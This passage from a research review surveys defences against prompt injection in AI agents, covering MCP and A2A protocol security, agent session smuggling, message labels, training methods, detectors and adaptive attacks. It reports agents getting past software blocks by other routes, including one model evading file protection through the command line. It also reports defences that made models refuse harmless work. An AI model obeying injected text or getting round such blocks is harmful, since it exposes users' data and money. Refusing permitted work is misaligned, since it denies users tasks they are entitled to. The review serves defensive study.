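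The overall figure of 12.4% probably makes AttestMCP look better than it would be in use. By default, it asks the user about data moving between servers. When the researchers tested that setting separately, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The 8.7% in the table matches their result for a complete ban on such movement, under which agents completed only 61.8% of tasks, compared with 94.2% with no restrictions.

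The tests also assumed that users read each permission request carefully, and they included no attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining attacks to injected text in legitimately retrieved content, a problem they don't think a protocol can fix.

MCP has changed since the version they studied. The July 2026 specification deprecates sampling, so new software shouldn't use it, although it will remain available for at least a year. A server that needs more information must now ask for it in its reply to a client's request instead of sending its own request. These changes address much of the sampling problem, but they don't separate one server's text from another's in the context.

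### What the 2026 IETF draft asks of servers

While Maloyan and Namiot want changes to MCP itself, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) proposes rules for the people who build and run servers. Syed submitted the working draft in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It expired on 3 December 2026.

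The draft's central rule is that a server must treat every value in a tool call as untrusted, because injected text may have influenced the model that wrote it. More specific rules follow from this:

- A server that opens web addresses must check the real network address at the moment it connects, and again after any redirect. It should refuse addresses inside a private network, which an attacker could otherwise reach through the server.
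- A tool that reads files must have access only to the folders it needs.
- The operating system or container should limit the server's network connections, in case the server's own checks fail.
- The server should keep logs that show who called which tool.

Another rule forbids servers from processing tool calls before the opening handshake with the client is complete. The July specification removed that handshake, so the rule no longer applies to software that follows the current version.

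MCP's specification already requires clients to distrust annotations from unknown servers, and the July release added compulsory checks to the login process. Syed's claim that the specification contains no binding security requirements therefore isn't quite right.

The draft identifies unfiltered outside content as a route for prompt injection, but its rules for developers don't require servers to filter or label that content. Instead, it advises operators to assume that any server handling such content is exposed to injection, and to limit what that server can do.

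## Protocol defences between one agent and another

MCP connects an agent to tools, but a job may also need an agent that another company runs. The mail assistant might find an invitation to a meeting in New York and ask a travel company's agent to book a flight. The assistant's model then reads the questions and answers that the travel company's agent writes. Many such exchanges use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later.

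### How A2A works

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the four things that A2A standardises:

- An agent card is a file that describes an agent, including its skills, where to send requests and how to log in.
- A message carries text, files, web addresses or structured data.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a state, such as working, waiting for input or completed.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a booking confirmation.

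Booking the flight would go roughly as follows.

1. The assistant's software fetches the travel agent's card from a standard address on the company's website.
2. It logs in using a method listed on the card and sends a message with the request.
3. The travel agent opens a task, or simply replies if the request is easy to answer.
4. If the travel agent needs more information, it pauses the task and asks. The assistant answers and the task resumes. A2A doesn't limit how often this can happen.
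5. The travel agent returns the artifact and marks the task as completed.

The assistant never sees the travel agent's model, tools, memory or plan. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assistant therefore can't check what the travel agent does with the user's data.

Text from the travel company can reach the assistant's model in the card, in a question or in the final result, but a signature protects only the card.

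### What a signed card proves

A client has to read an agent's card before it has any reason to trust that agent. *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, explains that someone who alters or replaces the card could send the client to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have.

To prevent this, the travel company's software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature to the card. The client rewrites the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changed the card's content after it was signed, the check fails.

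Version 1.0 of A2A, frozen in March 2026, specifies these steps exactly, but signing a card and checking the signature are both optional.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. An impostor can sign a false card with a different key, so the client also has to know whose key it is. Ghumare advises clients to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

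Even a genuine card from a known company may contain injected text, just as an MCP tool description can. The client's model may read the skill descriptions and examples on several cards to choose an agent.

Signing every message as well would let the receiver detect changes made in transit. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested the Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025. The Agent Communication Protocol made message signatures optional, and the researchers found that looser settings allowed tampering and data leaks. They recommend making integrity checks compulsory for each message. But these checks won't catch injected text that the travel agent itself writes, because its signature will be valid.

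Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that remain when everyone follows the rules. They turned the text of the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions between them. They then searched it for attacks that would work even if every party obeyed every requirement and turned on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. They found 11, including these three:

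- A client can add a task to another client's conversation, because the identifier that groups a conversation's tasks has no owner. The attacker can then read what the conversation has accumulated and influence its later exchanges.
- Agents check identity only between direct neighbours. If the travel agent passes work to an airline's agent, the airline can't verify who made the original request. A dishonest agent in the middle can collect the credentials that it forwards.
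- Nobody has to verify the skills on a card. A rogue agent can claim a skill, receive confidential data for the job and return an invented result.

These are gaps in the specification, and the researchers don't report attacks on real users. A careful developer could close the first gap by linking each conversation to the account that started it. Ghumare notes that A2A already recommends sending credentials outside the chain of messages, because every agent in the chain can read what passes through it. The researchers reported the first two problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

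### When the other agent abuses the conversation

Unit 42 showed how a hostile agent can exploit an A2A conversation without relying on any flaw in the protocol, a technique it calls agent session smuggling. The hostile agent can ask questions, study the answers and adjust its next message, whereas a hostile email or web page has only one chance to mislead the agent that reads it.

Both demonstrations used a financial assistant that had access to a user's investments and delegated market research to a hostile research assistant. In one, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless follow-up questions before delivering its report, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the other, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

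In both cases, the research assistant also delivered the market news the user wanted. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only that final answer.

Unit 42 hasn't seen the technique used outside its own tests. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, and higher where they belong to different organisations, which is the situation A2A was designed for. It recommends four measures:

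- **Confirmation through a separate channel.** Before a sensitive action, the software pauses and asks the user in a fixed part of the application or through a phone notification. The model can't write or change the question.
- **Context grounding.** The client records the purpose of the original request and compares each later message with it. If the research assistant starts asking about the client's tools, the client ends the session.
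- **Verified identity.** Agents present signed cards before they start work. This stops impostors, but Unit 42 acknowledges that it doesn't help if someone takes control of a trusted agent.
- **Visible activity.** The application shows the user tool calls and instructions from remote agents as they happen.

Unit 42 reports no tests of these measures. Confirmation would probably have stopped the share purchase, provided the notification showed the actual order rather than the model's explanation of it. It would have done less against the first demonstration, because the data leaked through answers to questions rather than an obviously sensitive action. Context grounding suits that case better, but a hostile agent can stay on topic. A research assistant asked about the stock market could lie about a company, and comparing its answer with the original request would reveal nothing unusual.

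### Agreeing on what a message means

Context grounding is an attempt to judge free text after it arrives. Fleming and colleagues at Cisco propose adding two layers on top of existing internet protocols so that agents agree beforehand on what their messages may contain.

The communication layer standardises a message's envelope, its purpose (such as a request, proposal or refusal) and the order in which agents reply. A2A and MCP already do much of this.

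The semantic layer above it would be new. It gives both agents a shared schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tasks and terms in some field of work and the details each task needs. The agents choose one in a short handshake:

1. The assistant's software lists the schemas it supports, with their version numbers.
2. The travel agent's software picks one that both support and says where to find the official copy.
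3. The assistant's software confirms the choice, and both sides lock it. From then on, the semantic layer checks each message against the schema before the receiving model sees it.

A travel schema might require a departure airport code, an arrival airport code and a date for every flight booking. If the user asks only for "New York", the semantic layer detects that the arrival code is ambiguous and sends a question about that field, instead of passing the vague request to the other model, which would have to guess.

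Attackers can then target the schema itself. Fleming and colleagues describe an attacker who distributes a false payment schema with the sender and recipient swapped, so that agents send money in the wrong direction. To prevent this, trusted bodies called schema authorities would sign the official versions, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. Agents would also refuse versions older than a set minimum, so that an attacker can't push them back to one with a known flaw.

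A "semantic firewall" would sit between the schema check and the agent's model and apply rules to the meaning of each field, whereas an ordinary firewall filters by network address. One suggested rule rejects payments above $10,000 unless the sender holds a particular credential. Another lets a known retailer's agent, but not an agent from a public website, place conditional orders. A third limits each agent to ten requests for clarification a minute, because answering them uses costly model time.

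None of these rules requires the firewall to recognise injected text in a valid field, which Fleming and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. They mention searching for known patterns or unusual text and using another model to check the text, but expect attackers to adapt to all of these, as spammers do to spam filters. For now, they would focus on limiting who may use which concepts and how often.

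Such rules could stop the travel agent from sending payment instructions, however it worded them. But injected text in a comments field could still get through. A rate limit would make little difference, because one message may be enough.

Fleming and colleagues have not built or tested the semantic layer. Their plan also needs whole industries to agree on schemas, which can be hard. An earlier attempt, the 2002 FIPA-ACL standard for messages between agents, let messages name a shared vocabulary but gave agents no way to negotiate one, and the formal vocabularies were cumbersome. Fleming and colleagues suggest starting with a single field, such as travel, and adding the handshake to A2A as an extension.

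*Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) makes the more modest suggestion that internet standards include a section for AI agents, mainly to help coding assistants implement them. It also asks protocol writers to highlight the security advice relevant to prompt injection wherever MCP or A2A might expose a protocol's fields to an agent, and to identify places where an agent could mistake a user's text for instructions. Developers could use this information to decide which fields to restrict or label.

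Steele and Birkholz submitted the draft to the IETF, and it expired on 9 May 2026. It includes a sample line of injected text, which agents reading the draft should ignore.

### A2AS and InterSAGE

Two other proposals attach more security information to agents and their messages. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework whose contributors include people from AWS, Google and Meta. Despite its name, it isn't part of A2A. The framework has five controls and covers everything that enters an agent's context, whether from users, tools or other agents.

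| Control | What it adds | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour certificate | A list of the tools, files and commands the agent may use | Software that checks the agent's actions |
| Authenticated prompt | A short code calculated from an input's content and origin | Software that can reject an input if the code doesn't match |
| Security boundary | Tags that show where each input came from | The model |
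| In-context defence | Instructions to distrust outside content | The model |
| Codified policy | Rules for the application, such as never sending email | The model |

In one of the paper's examples, a monitoring agent reads a log file that contains injected text and passes the text to a second agent that repairs systems. The tags and instructions might help both models recognise the attack. If they don't, the certificates still limit the monitoring agent to reading logs and the repair agent to a list of approved commands.

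The code on an authenticated prompt helps investigators trace the attack afterwards but doesn't reveal that the text is hostile.

Neelou and colleagues write that their in-context defences greatly reduce attack success rates, but they report no measurements and leave benchmarking to later work. They acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently, that small models may not follow them reliably, and that attacks in images could get past the defences. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role tags also give reason for caution, since a text's style influenced the models more than the tag around it did.

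*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on identity and permissions. Its design would work alongside A2A and MCP, and it addresses several of the gaps that Lotfi and colleagues found.

An agent would carry an identity card with separate proof of who developed it, which code it runs, who operates it and where. Someone who broke into the travel company's servers could then misuse its agent but couldn't pass it off as another developer's product. Each skill would come with a credential signed by its distributor and naming one particular agent, so another agent couldn't copy it. Before starting work, the client would check who issued the credential, whether it is current and whether the skill fits within the agent's permissions.

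When one agent delegates to another, permissions can only shrink. If the mail assistant may read the user's calendar but not change it, no agent further down the chain can gain permission to change it. The limits are part of signed credentials, so a mistake in a later policy can't widen them. Each agent also keeps a signed log in which every entry depends on the one before, so later changes can be detected.

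InterSAGE would make it harder for an agent to claim a skill it doesn't have or exceed the permissions delegated to it. It can't detect whether a properly identified agent is lying, and an agent misled by injected text can still misuse the permissions it has. Zou and colleagues present only a design, leaving detailed proofs, performance tests and reports of real use to later papers.

### Testing labels on incoming messages

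Two papers from October 2026 measure a simpler defence, in which the receiving agent's software labels messages from other agents as untrusted. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) uses "envelope" to mean more than the fields around a payload. The term also covers the channel through which content reaches an agent (such as A2A, a tool or stored memory), the rules on who may use that channel, and the source, trust label and importance that the agent's software assigns to the content.

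A single attack success rate doesn't show whether the model refused an attack or the surrounding software stopped it. To separate the two, Han recorded all the traffic between each agent's software and its model. An AI judge classified every run twice, each time as one of four outcomes, and a person decided the cases where the two verdicts differed.

Han tested three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five models against three versions of an attack that arrived over A2A, and ran each combination 20 times.

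| Outcome | What happened | Share of 900 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The model did none of the harmful work | 50.1% |
| Abandoned | The model started, then stopped on its own | 13.8% |
| Blocked | The model complied, but the agent's software stopped the action | 9.1% |
| Succeeded | The attacker obtained the protected data | 27.0% |

In one combination, the model complied with the attack in every run, but OpenClaw's software blocked it every time. The attack success rate of zero would have hidden the model's failures. In other combinations, the model often got around the blocks by trying another way to do the same thing.

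The attack succeeded in 12% of runs with Hermes, 24% with OpenClaw and 45% with Claude Code. Han traced part of the difference to a warning that Hermes adds to A2A messages, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. When Han replaced it with more neutral wording, one attack that had never succeeded worked in 12 of 20 runs. Adding similar warnings to tool content and stored memories also stopped the attack in those tests. The effect would probably be smaller elsewhere, because Han had chosen a model and attack for which the agent programs differed sharply.

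In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested whether an attacker could undo the warning by adding a false claim that the message came from the agent's own user. The table shows how often the model began to comply, including runs in which the software later stopped it. The strong label is the warning from Hermes, and the weak label is a milder one. Each figure comes from 100 runs across the five models.

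| Agent program | No added label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, false sender | Strong label, false sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

The strong label helped all three programs when the message made no false claim. When the message included the false claim, the strong label lost all its advantage over the weak label in Claude Code and about half in Hermes, but it still worked in OpenClaw. The three programs differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show which part of OpenClaw's design kept the label working.

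The sizes of these effects are uncertain, partly because Han tested the unlabelled agents on different days from the others. In a smaller comparison within a single day, the weak label still did better than no label, but only by 10 percentage points for OpenClaw and 17 for Claude Code, which could be chance. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often. The agents put no limits on what a logged-in remote agent could request, and stricter permissions would probably make the attack succeed less often.

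The agent's memory affected compliance even more than the label did. In tests with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent began to comply in 40% of runs when it had no relevant memory. The rate rose to 81% with a stored note that a similar attack had succeeded before, and fell to 6% with a note that it had failed. The rate with the note of success was high even under the strong label, so a warning on new messages may have little effect if the agent's memory records an earlier attack as successful.

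Han stresses that these results don't apply to messages with verified signatures. If the software can check who sent a message, it can reject a false claim about the sender before the model reads it. The label would still be useful for messages from real but dishonest agents, a case Han did not test separately.

The strong label also interfered with some legitimate work. Han gave OpenClaw and Claude Code two harmless jobs over A2A, using three models. OpenClaw completed every run, though one job took 13 to 19 seconds longer. With Claude Code, the results depended on the model. When the job was to register a calculator tool, GLM-5.3 went from completing all 20 runs to refusing all 20. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because it stopped when Claude Code's file protection blocked a change. MiniMax-M3 still completed every run, but in several it bypassed the same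 protection by using the command line.

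## Defences inside the model and on its input

Developers can make a model less likely to follow injected text without changing its tools or permissions. They can mark untrusted text (as with the warning labels that Han tested), train the model to give such text less authority, block text that looks suspicious, or remove any instructions and pass on the rest.

### Marking untrusted text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe a method developed at Microsoft. Before the mail assistant's model reads a message, ordinary software changes how the message looks. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in text that looks this way. There are three versions:

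- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the message.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole message.
- Encoding converts the message into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

The researchers tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each with an injection that tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A written warning alone barely helped. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

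Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them because the model made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because attackers can copy them.

Google tried a similar method on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the injected phrases, so the method would probably be less effective in some languages. In tests reported in *PIPETTE*, a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters lowered the average attack success rate on the small model Qwen3-4B only from 33.3% to 29.1%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, called sandwiching, lowered it to 17.1%.

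### Training a model to rank its instructions

Marking relies on a model that never learned what the marks mean. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to give the developer's system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. The model should follow a lower-priority instruction if it fits the higher-priority ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

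The training data included lower-priority instructions that fit with higher-priority ones and others that conflicted with them. For the first kind, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different priority levels. The model learned to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority text. The researchers also had another model write injections for web search results, and rewarded it when these misled the model they were defending.

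The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attempts to extract its system prompt 63% better than a comparison model. Its resistance to types of attack left out of its training also improved, by up to 34%. But it refused more harmless requests in two tests whose requests resembled attacks or asked about the system prompt.

The training also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. That suits an assistant that only summarises mail, but not a coding agent whose user has told it to follow a README. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this kind of training also makes correct labels more important, because the model gives more weight to any text that the surrounding software labels as privileged.

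### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels, instructions and data. A program called the front end puts both into a fixed template, separated by tokens reserved as delimiters. It repeatedly deletes any copies of these delimiters from the data until none remain, so one that a stranger types into an email doesn't reach the model.

The researchers then fine-tune a model on this format. They leave half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they add an instruction from a different example to the data, if there is any. They put a fake answer before some of these added instructions to make the original task look finished. The correct response always answers only the original instruction.

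On two models with 7 billion parameters, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time with StruQ, compared with up to 96% without it. The models' usefulness barely changed. However, the strongest optimised attacks, which a program refines for each case, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

Two of the same researchers, working with a new group, later identified a likely reason. StruQ makes the right answer more probable, but a language model has so many possible answers that this does little to suppress the one the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train the model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. They build each pair as follows:

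1. Take an ordinary training example, such as an instruction to summarise an email, together with the email and a good summary.
2. Pick another example at random, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, with its answer.
3. Add the question to the end of the email.
4. Record the summary as the preferred answer and the answer about dinosaurs as the rejected one.

Software can do all of this by joining pieces of text, so nobody has to write attacks or compare answers. The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, a standard training method that minimises this quantity:

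loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(good) / *p*₀(good) ) − log( *p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives a particular answer to the doctored email, and *p*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives the same answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how close the model has to stay to the copy.

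At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the loss is about 0.693. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the summary and half as likely to answer the question about dinosaurs, the loss falls to about 0.626. Comparing the model with the copy also discourages drift into incoherent text, which can happen if training only raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other.

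The researchers tested SecAlign on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that already followed instructions well. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time respectively without a defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. The models remained as useful as before. But most of these tests only checked whether an attack could make the model begin its answer with a particular word, which is much simpler than an agent's work over many steps.

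### Training against attacks that keep changing

StruQ and SecAlign prepare all their attacks before training begins. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026) instead changes the attacks as the model improves. It gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote a lower-priority message to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule, tried it on the current version, and revised it based on the result.

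A model could score well in such training by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on safety tests.

On OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, the model resisted 44% of attacks before the training and 100% after it. Its score on a public test that also included injections rose only from 88% to 91%. Its answers in ordinary conversation became slightly worse. Judges preferred them to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

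### Detecting suspicious text

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it but can add a detector, a separate program that classifies text as safe or suspicious. Many detectors, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks.

Other detectors test whether a text changes a model's behaviour. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and again with an unrelated, harmless task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text.

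*PIPETTE* compared these detectors on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, with Qwen3-4B as the agent. The table averages the results over five types of static attack.

| Detector | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
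| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

Every detector reduced the number of tasks the agent completed under attack. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Data Sentinel discard the whole tool result when they flag it, so if a stranger emails to move a meeting to Thursday and the email also contains injected text, the mail assistant loses the new date. PromptGuard stopped every attack of two types, but 31.2% of the attacks written with knowledge of the agent's tools still succeeded.

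False alarms can make a detector unusable. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged something. No attack succeeded, but when nobody was attacking, the share of tasks completed fell from 69.1% to 7.2% for GPT-4o and from 88.7% to 8.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Most of the text an agent reads is harmless, so users would encounter false alarms far more often than attacks.

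### Removing the instructions and keeping the rest

Das and colleagues built CommandSans to clean text instead of blocking it. A small model flags each token of a tool result that belongs to an instruction meant for an AI system. The software deletes the flagged tokens and passes on the rest. A request for a colleague to mail a form stays because it addresses a person.

To train this model, the researchers had GPT-4 mark the instructions to AI in 4,000 samples of ordinary training data, none of them malicious. They chose a type of model that can label text but can't follow instructions, which makes it harder for an attacker to hijack the cleaner itself.

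On AgentDojo, CommandSans lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.7% to 5.8%, or to 3.5% with some attacks added to its training data. A similar model trained to recognise only malicious injections lowered the rate only to 21.9%. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks with CommandSans, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed fewer (84.5%, down from 88.7%). CommandSans worked less well on program code and tables, which differed from its training data.

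DataFilter also considers what the user asked for. It is a fine-tuned language model that receives both the user's request and the untrusted text, and writes out a version of the text without the injection (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*). If the user asks for a summary of an email containing a to-do list, for example, the filter has to keep the commands in the list because they belong to the task.

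Across three sets of tests, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and usefulness by about 1%. With PromptArmor, a similar defence that prompts a general-purpose model to find the injections, 5.9% of attacks succeeded and usefulness fell by 4.1%. The researchers didn't test optimised attacks, which they consider harder to carry out against commercial models.

Both cleaners rely on the agent not needing the instructions they delete. CommandSans would probably remove directions for coding agents from a README, even if the user had asked the agent to follow them. Neither tool checks for false statements or forged records.

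### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many of these low attack success rates came from static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive tests on 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

For each defence, the researchers chose an automated attack that seemed likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power to improve over many attempts, using the results of earlier ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. The table shows the best automated results for nine of the defences against prompt injection.

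| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Prompting | Over 95% for both |
| StruQ | Training | 100% of the cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detection | Over 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | Detection | 71% |
| MELON | Detection | 95% |

The attacks also got past Data Sentinel every time, and got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

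Static tests misled developers partly because the test sets were small and reused attacks that had worked on earlier models. A defence designed around similar examples can stop those attacks without stopping new ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time.

Some developers had tested their defences with automated attacks, but these were usually general-purpose and run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation is convincing only if the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

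Their study doesn't show how much effort a real attack would take. In the detector tests, for example, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the mail assistant normally couldn't. The researchers still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They didn't test DataFilter or CommandSans, but DataFilter's developers expect the most sophisticated attacks could get past it too.

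### When more training attacks led to a weaker agent

An agent can be trained on attacks found by a strong automated attacker. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* showed that training on a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker agent than training on a smaller collection.

The researchers ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 560 practice tasks. They saved every successful attack and used each collection to retrain the models in two ways, reinforcement learning and supervised training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries the tasks and earns a reward for finishing the user's job without following the injection. In supervised training, it learns to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour.

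They then tested the retrained agents on 40 different tasks with three attacks not used in the training. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best. The last collection for each model comes from the researchers' own attack tool.

| Model | Source of training attacks | Attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
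| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith, training on the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent, probably because the attacks were repetitive. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can count as variety. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

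The evidence for this comes from a test of only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The only large difference is the first one, where attacks hijacked the agent on 19 tasks instead of 11. The other three differences are one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to tasks known to be vulnerable rather than to everyday use.

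PIPETTE's own attack tool measures variety by strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the software groups these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. A new attack earns an extra reward if it succeeds in a way the listed strategies don't already cover. This tool produced the largest collections of attacks and the most resistant agents, which suggests that having many attacks does no harm if they are varied.

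Retraining can also make agents too cautious. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 40.2%. The full PIPETTE method avoids this by teaching the agent to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. During training, it also rewards individual tokens that the model would be more likely to write if it were told about the injection and instructed to continue the user's task. Llama trained with the full method completed 41.2% of the ordinary tasks.

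Attackers that revised their injections up to about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against three models trained with PIPETTE. Before the training, they succeeded on 92.5% of the tasks against the most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B. But the attackers used a small model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so this was an easier test than the one Nasr and colleagues set.

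### Can training solve the problem?

Pant and colleagues' proof is one reason to doubt that training alone can ever guarantee safety. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2024 that their trained models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether language models could become robust enough for high-stakes work as agents. Two years later, Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to attack their improved GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate started low but kept rising.

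SecAlign's developers were more optimistic, because its results against optimised attacks suggested to them that models secure against prompt injection might be possible. The 96% attack success rate against Meta SecAlign a year later weakens that case considerably. But Nasr and colleagues don't dismiss all training. In earlier research on image recognition, generating new attacks during training made models meaningfully more robust, although only against the types of attack used. *IH-Challenge* applies this approach to language models.

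The best evidence that such training helps comes from a test in which people kept revising their attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 workers and paid them bonuses for success. The workers broke the original GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the trained version on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second model checked the answers. The tasks involved rules such as keeping a PIN secret, so the figures don't directly measure how often a hostile email would hijack an agent.

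Training cut the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, and adding the checking model cut it to 0.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once against the original model, 33% against the trained model and 18% with the checking model added. Training would stop many attackers who try only once or twice, but a persistent attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding.

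## Defences that limit what the agent may do

Neither training nor filtering stops every injection, so some developers assume that the model will occasionally follow injected instructions. They let it propose any tool call, but a conventional program uses fixed rules to determine which calls run. Because this program doesn't interpret the message, an attacker can't get a call approved just by rewording it.

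### Rules from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues point out that these defences apply ideas that are about fifty years old. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A mail assistant that shows its user a summary each morning needs to read messages but not send them. If it has no tool for sending mail, a stranger's injected request to send a message fails even when the model tries to carry it out.

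A reference monitor is a program that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that it be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. A language model is a poor reference monitor because nobody can verify how it will respond to every input, and the attacker's text might fool it as well as the agent.

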